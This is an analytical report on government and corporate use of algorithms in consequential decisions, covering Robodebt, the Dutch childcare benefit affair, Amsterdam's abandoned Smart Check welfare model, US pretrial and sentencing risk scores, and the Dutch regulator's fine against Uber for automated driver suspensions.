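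Publication would have been the most useful of these safeguards for Robodebt. Officials had known about the legal problem since 2014, so more internal checking might only have produced another draft that nobody read. If the department had published its rule of dividing annual pay by 26, any welfare lawyer could have seen the fault in the first month. For the aged-care tool, publication would open the regression equations to the scrutiny the Ombudsman wants, but would not by itself let an assessor change a result. European law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. Holmes's recommendations do not go that far, and letting assessors override the tool would still need separate legislation.

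From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act requires federal agencies and many companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they make using computer programs. This covers decisions that significantly affect people and that a program makes or substantially helps to make. The policies must also state what kinds of personal information the programs use. An older Australian will be able to learn from such a policy that an algorithm set her level of care, but not why she was assigned level 4.

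## The Netherlands: scoring people for welfare fraud

While Robodebt was calculating debts by simple division, the Dutch tax authority was using a learned model to decide which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. The model contributed less to the harm than many accounts suggest. Amsterdam began work on its own fraud model in 2019, hoping to avoid a repeat, and abandoned it in 2023 after a short live trial.

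Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for formal childcare, and about 583,000 Dutch households received it around 2020. The state pays in advance based on what parents report, then checks and recovers any excess later, which makes the system easy to abuse. In what the Dutch call the "Bulgarian fraud", a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Politicians had been pressing for tougher action since 2011, and they pressed harder after that scandal.

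### What the model took in

The Dutch finance ministry described the model in a letter to parliament after the affair (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Staff built it in 2013 from old claims that colleagues had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. It used a few dozen indicators, including income, existing benefit debts, whether the parent had a partner, the number of children, and the distance from home to the childcare provider. Fitting the model to the old claims set the indicators' weights and cut-off points. For example, if errors were more common among parents living over 10 kilometres from their provider, a longer distance raised the score.

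Each month, before payments went out, the program gave new claims and changes to existing ones a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Staff manually checked the claims with the highest scores. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection regulator, found in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020) that staff received the 100 highest-scoring claims. The ministry said the number depended on how many staff were free.

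One indicator was whether the parent had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. A parent with a Dutch and a Moroccan passport counted as Dutch, so the model did not single out dual nationals, although people often assume it did. The benefits department said it used the indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in its staff's experience, foreign parents made more mistakes on the forms. The indicator's weight shrank as the training data gained more correct claims from foreign parents, and in October 2018 the department removed it from the childcare model because it no longer helped to predict errors. The regulator ruled that using the indicator had been unlawful and discriminatory, since less intrusive means were available. The tax authority had told the regulator in 2017 that nationality was not a selection criterion, and did not correct this until 2019.

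Even without that indicator, the model would have concentrated on poor families. City dwellers, foreigners, single parents and households with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented among the thousand highest scores. This is partly because low earners receive the largest benefits, but the ministry accepted that it could not rule out bias. The department had evaluated the model's technical performance and yield over the years, but it did not properly examine whom the model selected until an outside committee asked at the end of 2019.

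### What the checking staff knew

The employee who opened a selected file knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. Hiding the score had some merit, because she could not defer to a score she could not see. But she still knew that the system had picked the claim. Without the reason, she could not ask a specific question that might have resolved the concern, such as why the nursery was so far away. She checked the whole claim against the law and, if she found something wrong, asked the parent for documents.

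This was a choice about how to organise the work and had little to do with the mathematics. The model produced a scorecard that assigned points to each indicator, so a specialist with the card could have added up any parent's total. In a later experiment with 500 rent benefit claims, the department told checkers why the system had selected each claim and had them tell the claimant.

During the check, the department withheld the first payment on a new claim, sometimes for months, or the increase an existing claimant had requested. If the parent did not send the documents, or the department lost them, it could wrongly cut the benefit. The department also used checked claims as new training examples for the model. A claim that failed because of a lost contract could therefore have led the model to rate similar parents as more likely to submit incorrect claims. The department also added some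 randomly selected claims, which would have reduced this effect but not removed it.

### How a small error became a large debt

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the state pays €10,800 and the parent €1,200. The parent can prove that she paid €1,000 of her share but has no receipt for the other €200. For years the tax authority held that a parent who could not prove the full cost had no right to any benefit for that year. It demanded the whole €10,800 back, although an ordinary reading of fairness would have reduced her benefit only a little. A family with several children in childcare for several years could owe more than its annual income. If the authority decided that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it also refused her a normal payment plan.

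Parents could appeal, but the highest court for benefit cases, a division of the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law, which left no room for a proportionate reduction. Lower courts mostly followed. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and ruled that the authority could base the benefit on what a parent had actually paid, although Parliament had not amended the law. The court later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

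The leading Dutch court sided with the department for most of the affair, so a parent who did everything right and appealed to the highest level could still lose. In Australia, tribunal members had rejected the department's method.

### How much of the harm the model caused

Amnesty International has described the model's role in two different ways. Its press release *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributed the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents to the algorithmic system. In the question-and-answer sheet for the same report, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), it called the model a small but important part of the scandal.

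The second description fits the evidence better. If the model sent staff 100 childcare claims a month from April 2013 to November 2019, it sent about 8,000 in total, far fewer than the number of parents affected. The monthly figure may have been higher in some years. Many other families came under suspicion because a special anti-fraud team investigated whole childcare agencies and the parents who used them. The team started from tip-offs and other signs of fraud, and its staff looked up parents' nationalities themselves. In 2012, the year before the model existed, one mother of three, then a student, received a letter demanding more than €100,000.

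The model affected which parents came under scrutiny, but the law, as officials and judges read it, determined how severe the consequences could be. Under a proportionate rule, a parent with a high score would have faced a delay and some paperwork, whereas the all-or-nothing rule could have ruined even a parent picked at random. The model was still to blame for directing checks towards foreigners and poor single parents, who had the least money to survive a delay and were probably the least able to fight a demand. A better model would not have prevented parents from being ruined, though it would have spread the harm more evenly or shifted it to people with more errors in their paperwork.

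### Resignation and compensation

A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021, but he won the election two months later and led the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation of the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million in December 2021 for its handling of nationality data.

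Nobody has an exact count of the victims. Journalists commonly cite nearly 35,000 parents wrongly accused over six years, while about 69,500 applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources inside the operation said the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received €30,000 or more after a light check, whereas the state had once demanded a receipt for every euro. The ministry is not asking for the money back. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for people with real losses.

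By 2026 the redress agency had assessed nearly all the applicants, and the work had moved on to compensation for further losses, such as homes and careers. The government wants to make an offer to every parent entitled to this compensation by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation most parents choose to handle their claims completes about 300 a month and would need to reach 675. Some parents also lost custody of their children during the affair. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that a promised review of all those cases was on hold. According to parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), a court in The Hague published a ruling in late November that the state is liable for harm to the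 children of one affected parent.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam pays welfare benefits to about 35,000 people. When someone applies, a caseworker reviews the application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. In more than half of these investigations, they find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to do this first screening, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find more errors among them.

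The fullest account is a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, published as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). The city gave the reporters several versions of the model. It could not legally share applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the method and gives the detailed figures.

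Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine". This kind of model learns a separate curve for each characteristic, showing how risk changes with it, and essentially adds the results together. An employee can therefore see how much an applicant's savings or past addresses contributed to her score. The city used 15 characteristics, including assets, income, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background. The city referred applicants who scored above 0.56 to investigators.

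The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems that no choice of characteristics could fix. The model learned from the judgements of earlier investigators, which the city admitted were partly subjective. And more than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

### Testing for bias before the launch

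To test whether a model is fair, someone has to choose what to count. Lighthouse Reports compared the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
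| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three rows, but the last row shows that flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The figures imply that investigators would have found about 60% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating and 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ in this way, closing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. Amsterdam chose to close the gap on the second row, because needless investigations are a burden and the city wanted the groups to bear it equally.

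The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were wrongly flagged almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The team then reweighted the training data. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and among the other cases it did the reverse. The new model therefore learned a weaker link between the traits common among non-Western applicants and a need for investigation. The gap in wrongful flags nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

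The correction widened the gap on the last measure in the table. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned of this kind of problem in general terms. A model that treats migrants fairly on average may still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain districts, and the groups soon become too small to test.

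### The clients' council objects

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultants Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. The city first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and the council's criticism led the designers to drop age and use fewer characteristics. After two more meetings, the council stopped taking part. It wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end, and that scoring everyone was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

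Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. He may be right, but the council's main objection was to treating every applicant as a possible suspect. That objection does not depend on emotion or on the model's accuracy, and reweighting the model does not answer it. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) also argues that risk profiling undermines the presumption of innocence. The city could reply that its caseworkers already screened every application for irregularities. A stronger reply would have been to ask the council whether it wanted any screening at all, which was a political question. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, when the plans for the pilot were complete.

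### The pilot and the decision to stop

For about three months in mid-2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the model in the national algorithm register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, another investigated, and a third made the final decision. The city stressed that this was not automated decision-making, which Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts, but a flag could still lead to a home visit from an investigator.

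The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. The bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners.

The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was set on data in which half the cases deserved investigation, which made it too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model flagged 200 people, half of them wrongly, and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean that 55 women and 45 men were wrongly flagged. A hundred tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The comparison with caseworkers is also weaker than it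 sounds. According to the joint investigation's main article, a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but in Lighthouse Reports' account of the method, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening altogether, which would leave only earlier periods to compare it with.

De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months of testing. They conceded that they could not meet the city's own standard, which was to be able to say "definitely" that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with such a bias. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

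So the recommended precautions did not produce a usable system, but after three months and 1,600 applications they gave the city results it could not dismiss. The tax authority ran its model for more than six years before anyone there properly examined whom it selected. Rotterdam, which also scored welfare recipients, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test for bias against vulnerable groups. Amsterdam had fixed its measure of fairness in advance and treated the launch as a trial that could fail. It also had unusually strong reasons to be careful, because the childcare affair had just shown politicians how much a scandal could damage them. Its openness had limits, since the register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still repeats the pre-pilot claim that it was fairer and more effective than staff.

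### The caseworkers' own bias

Stopping the pilot returned the first screening to caseworkers, and the city had evidence that they were biased too. While preparing the model, the team had applied the same test to the caseworkers' selections, which agencies rarely do. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than foreigners. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the withdrawal "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff.

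Their complaint is partly fair. The city corrected the model's bias, tested it again and cancelled it when the bias returned, but made no comparable effort to correct its caseworkers. Still, the pilot gave the city no good reason to prefer the model, which showed the same two biases and sent more people to investigators. When asked about discrimination in the existing process, Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said the council had always pointed it out. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by the middle of 2025.

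## The United States: risk scores and the judges who use them

Many American courts have given judges risk scores for years, so researchers there have had much longer than the three months Amsterdam had to compare a model with its staff. The courts also assign cases to judges more or less at random, which also helps researchers. A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something the court wants to prevent, usually missing a court date or committing a new crime. Judges see pretrial scores when they decide whether someone just arrested should await trial at home or in jail, and other scores at sentencing. They may disregard the score in either case, which Australian aged-care assessors could not do.

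### How a criminal record becomes a score

Over 40 American jurisdictions have adopted a pretrial tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. It uses a defendant's age, charges and criminal history, but not race or gender. The formula is public and short enough to work out by hand. To score the risk of missing court, it adds one point for a pending charge, one for an earlier conviction, and two for a single missed court date in the past two years. A defendant with all three has four points, which a table converts to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. The PSA also scores the risk of a new crime and flags a raised risk of violence. A local formula turns these results into a recommendation, such as release on a signature or cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit with the court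 to go free.

COMPAS, which some states use at sentencing, is less open. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret, although researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a simple weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on such tools and conclude that most use old-fashioned statistics of this kind. The only advanced machine-learning model they could find in use was at Pennsylvania's parole board. So when judges and defendants cannot see how a score was produced, the cause is usually secrecy and lack of training rather than the mathematics.

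Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, describe how judges receive risk scores in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judge gets a short report with two scores, a recommendation and the facts they are based on, along with details the program does not use. One report concerned a homeless defendant accused of endangering the welfare of children. The program recommended release with regular in-person check-ins. The officer who prepared the report recommended a harsher result, citing a threat to others, signs of mental illness and similar charges already pending. Judges usually decide from the report before the hearing, which takes place by video and lasts less than five minutes.

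The scores predict offending better than chance. According to a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, if a pretrial tool scores one released defendant who went on to offend and one who did not, it gives the offender the higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores.

### Loomis and the secret formula

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to driving a stolen car and evading police. The report for his sentencing included three COMPAS bar charts, all showing a high risk of reoffending. The report also warned against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the trial judge, Scott Horne, gave him six years in prison and said COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community".

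Loomis argued on appeal that this violated his right to due process, because he could not challenge the scientific validity of a formula that Northpointe would not reveal and because COMPAS took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The judges noted that Loomis could check the answers and criminal records that went into the score, and accepted the use of gender because it made the predictions more accurate.

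But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it, but must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports must also carry warnings which, according to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, state that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates Black offenders too high. Horne had given other reasons, so the court held that the score had not determined his decision.

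The distinction between informing a sentence and determining it is hard to apply. If Horne's other reasons were enough by themselves, he did not need the score, and if they were not, the score made the difference, which the court forbids. A score might legitimately make a judge more confident of a conclusion he had already reached, but he may not know whether that was its only effect, and an appeal court sees only the reasons he gives. The warnings don't help much, since a judge who learns that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know how far to discount it.

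Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted sentencing judges to put on record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. She would also have let Northpointe file a brief explaining COMPAS, which her colleagues had refused. The court approved the use of a tool whose formula it had not seen, on the ground that a human judge would limit its influence. Later experiments tested whether judges can do that.

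### The case for letting the model decide

The best-known argument for delegating bail decisions comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues. Using records of more than 750,000 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013, they fitted a model made of many small decision trees and asked what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release.

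Two problems make such a comparison difficult. First, a judge may have aims other than preventing misconduct, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may serve another aim well. Kleinberg's team chose to study bail decisions partly because the law lets judges consider little besides the risk of misconduct in those decisions. Second, nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

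The researchers dealt with the missing outcomes by using the differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, a strict one releases 80, and defendants are assigned to judges at random. The two groups of 100 should then be much alike. The researchers know what all 90 people released by the lenient judge did next. They remove the 10 with the highest predicted risk, as if the model had jailed them, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. If 12 of the strict judge's group missed court but only 9 of the model's group did, the model's selection was better, and showing this required no guess about what anyone in jail would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what the judges had seen that was missing from the model's data.

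"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that its model could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. The model could reduce racial disparities at the same time. The first figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because "crime" here mainly means missed court dates.

The judges' mistakes had a pattern. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%, and they gave too much weight to the current charge. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. A second model, which the team trained to imitate the judges, outperformed them, apparently because it applied their habits consistently. Team members Jens Ludwig and Mullainathan later wrote that even the same judge treats cases differently from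 day to day.

This result is now historical. No judge in the data saw the model's predictions, and in 2020 New York ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Researchers have kept studying the same records. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) makes weaker assumptions about what judges want and still estimates that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes. Replacing judges with a model only where they made such mistakes improved the results, but whether replacing them everywhere did so depended on how bad one thinks it is to jail someone needlessly.

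Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black New Yorkers to the release decisions rather than to differences in risk (*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, 2022). A model that learns from those decisions can discriminate too. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), the same economists corrected for the missing outcomes and obtained fairer and more accurate models.

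### What Kentucky's judges did with the scores

A simulation assumes that judges follow the model. Kentucky, which has used some form of pretrial scoring since the 1970s, made it mandatory in 2011. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, examined more than a million cases from before and after the change. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points within months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared as judges went "back to their prior ways". The total number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and missed court dates and new crimes increased.

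A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the scores from the effects of the law's other changes. The economist Alex Albright could isolate the effect of one change because Kentucky's judges had already received risk predictions before 2011, and the new law added an explicit recommendation in some cases. Her paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, even though the prediction stayed the same. Her results fit the idea that a recommendation gives judges no new information about defendants but makes them less exposed to blame, because a judge can say she followed it if someone she released commits a serious crime.

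Virginia tried using risk scores at sentencing to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that many judges there ignored the recommendations too, and that the scores' influence declined over time. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* presents their evidence from both states as a problem for anyone who hopes to reduce jail populations with risk scores. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, however, MDRC found that the county released more defendants after it adopted the PSA and saw no rise in missed court dates or new charges. The county changed other policies at the same time, and those may explain much of the result.

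### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in court. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioners who hold first hearings there saw the PSA's results in a random half of cases. PBS Wisconsin described one hearing at which a prosecutor wanted $300 in cash bail from a man with three pending cases and a missed court date. The commissioner said, "I think it's a close call," then decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment" and released him on a signature.

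Such hearings were less common than one might expect. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data and compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, including in the half of cases where the commissioner never saw it:

| Decision and recommendation | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
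| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Released, though the PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, though the PSA recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Agreement rose from about 70% to 75.5%, so seeing the recommendation changed the decision in roughly one case in 18.

The researchers then asked whether the decisions had become more accurate. They could count the people whom the commissioner released on a signature and police later arrested again, but they couldn't directly count those who had to post bail needlessly, because nobody knows how they would have behaved without it. The cases had been divided at random, however, so each half should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. If fewer of these people were released in one half, more of them must have been given cash bail. By this method, the researchers found that the PSA made no significant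 difference to the commissioner's error rate.

Following the PSA automatically would have been worse, because it recommended cash bail for more people who did not need it. The evidence favoured the judge's decisions if a needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that ratio, it favoured neither. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), found tentative signs that the PSA spared some women unnecessarily harsh decisions and led to stricter ones for men with high scores.

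In a longer version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also tested Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, by giving it the PSA's inputs for each person and asking it to choose between release and cash bail. Its choices were harsher and less accurate than the commissioner's. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because Llama 3 is far behind current systems and was given a dozen facts and no records of how earlier defendants had behaved.

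*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crimes, commissioners released 45% on a signature when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. Yet 28% of all defendants in the PSA half were accused of new crimes, compared with 27% in the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change either. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA did not distinguish risks well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores.

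### Judges who override well and badly

The mid-Atlantic city had a better tool, which its own officials had built and tested on local defendants, and the judges there did worse. Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the program in 18% of cases, rejecting about 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

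A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict program, so the researchers compared each judge with the program at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the program had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Random assignment again let them estimate the outcomes they could not see.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the program, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than at random. The 10% who beat the program resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

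The better judges seem to have made good use of facts the program lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on race and other demographic factors. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

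The findings from the two places are consistent. Dane County's commissioners were more accurate than a tool that predicted poorly there, and most of the mid-Atlantic judges were less accurate than a tool that predicted well. So a court has to test its risk score on its own defendants, rather than rely on research from elsewhere, to learn whether its judges should defer to the score.

### Trusting a score too much or too little

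American judges seem to err more often by rejecting good advice from risk scores than by trusting the scores too much. The usual worry is that automation bias will cause too much trust, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges rely on scores too much. Judges often override the scores, the influence of scores in Virginia faded, and in one laboratory study people changed their own prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the machine's. People may reject good advice because they saw the machine fail once or because they trust their own impressions more.

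Judges who reject sound advice in some cases may still show automation bias in close ones, where averages would hide it. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the exact score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Defendants just above and just below that arbitrary cut-off posed almost the same risk, so the recommendation itself must have influenced some judges.

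The problem also appears outside courts. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments from many fields and found that people with AI help did better than people alone but, on average, worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) replies that study design may partly explain this, because people need to see outcomes to learn when advice is good. Laboratory work on crime prediction supports this explanation, since participants who learned immediately whether each guess was right did considerably better than participants in other studies without immediate feedback.

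Judges are badly placed to learn in this way. They may hear when someone they released commits a serious crime, but nobody can tell them whether a person they jailed would have come back to court. They get feedback on only one of the two possible errors, which pushes them towards caution.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Many laws and policies address the risks of algorithms by requiring that a person make the final decision. Ben Green, a scholar of public policy and technology, reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot provide the required oversight because they don't reliably spot a tool's errors or weigh its advice well. In his view, the policies then do harm by making a flawed tool look safe. An agency can adopt a system it could not otherwise defend, and when something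 goes wrong, blame falls on the front-line official who was supposed to catch the error. Green would require agencies, before using an algorithm, to show that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and to get democratic approval.

In *Loomis*, the court accepted a secret formula because a judge would supervise it, but cited no evidence that judges could. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage conflicting pressures. He argues that scores can lend legitimacy to judges' decisions, although errors in the scores can also undermine it. A judge who cites a score only when it supports her decision is hardly supervising the tool.

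The main reply is that some people do override well. Angelova and colleagues give the best evidence for this, but only about six of their 62 judges (10%) did so. Their results support Green's claim about most officials but count against extending it to all of them. They also suggest measuring how each judge's overrides turn out and giving more discretion to those who use it well, a remedy Green does not emphasise. A court could not pick these judges by seniority or reputation, since the six looked much like everyone else. Most oversight policies give every judge the last word, which protects bad overrides as much as good ones.

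Dane County is a harder case for Green because the commissioners there did better than the tool would have done alone. Their freedom to ignore it spared some people a needless cash bail. Green could answer that the county should never have adopted so weak a tool, but the trial revealed that weakness, and the county could hardly have run the trial without showing commissioners the score.

### What an accuracy comparison leaves out

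All these studies count how often a decision matches what a defendant later does. This method works best for bail because the law gives bail judges a narrow aim. A sentencing judge must also consider what the offender deserves, whether punishment will deter others, and whether to show mercy. Virginia's judges often departed from the recommendations to be more lenient, and an offender's age, marital status and job helped to predict when they would. In a study of accuracy, this mercy counts as error. The same discretion produced longer sentences for Black offenders, so anyone who defends it has to explain how judges could show mercy without that disparity.

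In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges responded to how sympathetic the defendant was and paid little attention to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse. No record of later behaviour could show whether the judges or GPT-4o decided better.

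A score also gives a defendant no reasons he can dispute. It places him among people with similar records, some of whom offended, and does not explain why he would. In a guide for judges, Robinson, Sassaman and Stevenson (2018), *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, write that "risks don't just have magnitudes" but "also have flavors". One man may miss court because he has fled the state and another because he had no bus fare. Both could have the same score, but a ride would solve the second man's problem. Robinson and colleagues accept scores as a first screen for releasing large numbers of people immediately and automatically. Used this way, a score can lead to the wrong person's release but not to anyone's detention.

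Somebody also has to choose what the score predicts. Most tools predict arrests or convictions because courts have records of them, but many crimes never lead to an arrest, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol. Records of missed court dates are more reliable. Even if a judge knew exactly who would offend, she still wouldn't know whether bail would prevent it. Griffin and colleagues estimated that the commissioner's bail decision changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people arrested in Dane County.

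## Uber drivers and borrowers: the law on fully automated decisions

When Uber's software flagged a European driver for suspected fraud, it also shut his account. The Dutch data protection regulator found that no person took part, and in August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000. The regulator relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone. Article 22 is strict where it applies, but a company may hope to avoid it by having an employee approve what the software has already decided.

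### How drivers lost their accounts

From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and customer ratings. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, mentions two patterns that the software treated as signs of fraud: taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare, and accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Drivers suspected of fraud temporarily lost their accounts. Drivers with low ratings could also be locked out, and they lost their accounts permanently if their ratings stayed low, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the EDPB, the board on which Europe's data protection regulators sit. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were shut.

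The case began when 171 French drivers complained to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which took the matter to the French regulator, the CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch regulator led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to two fines, one of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and one of €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the third fine to the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions.

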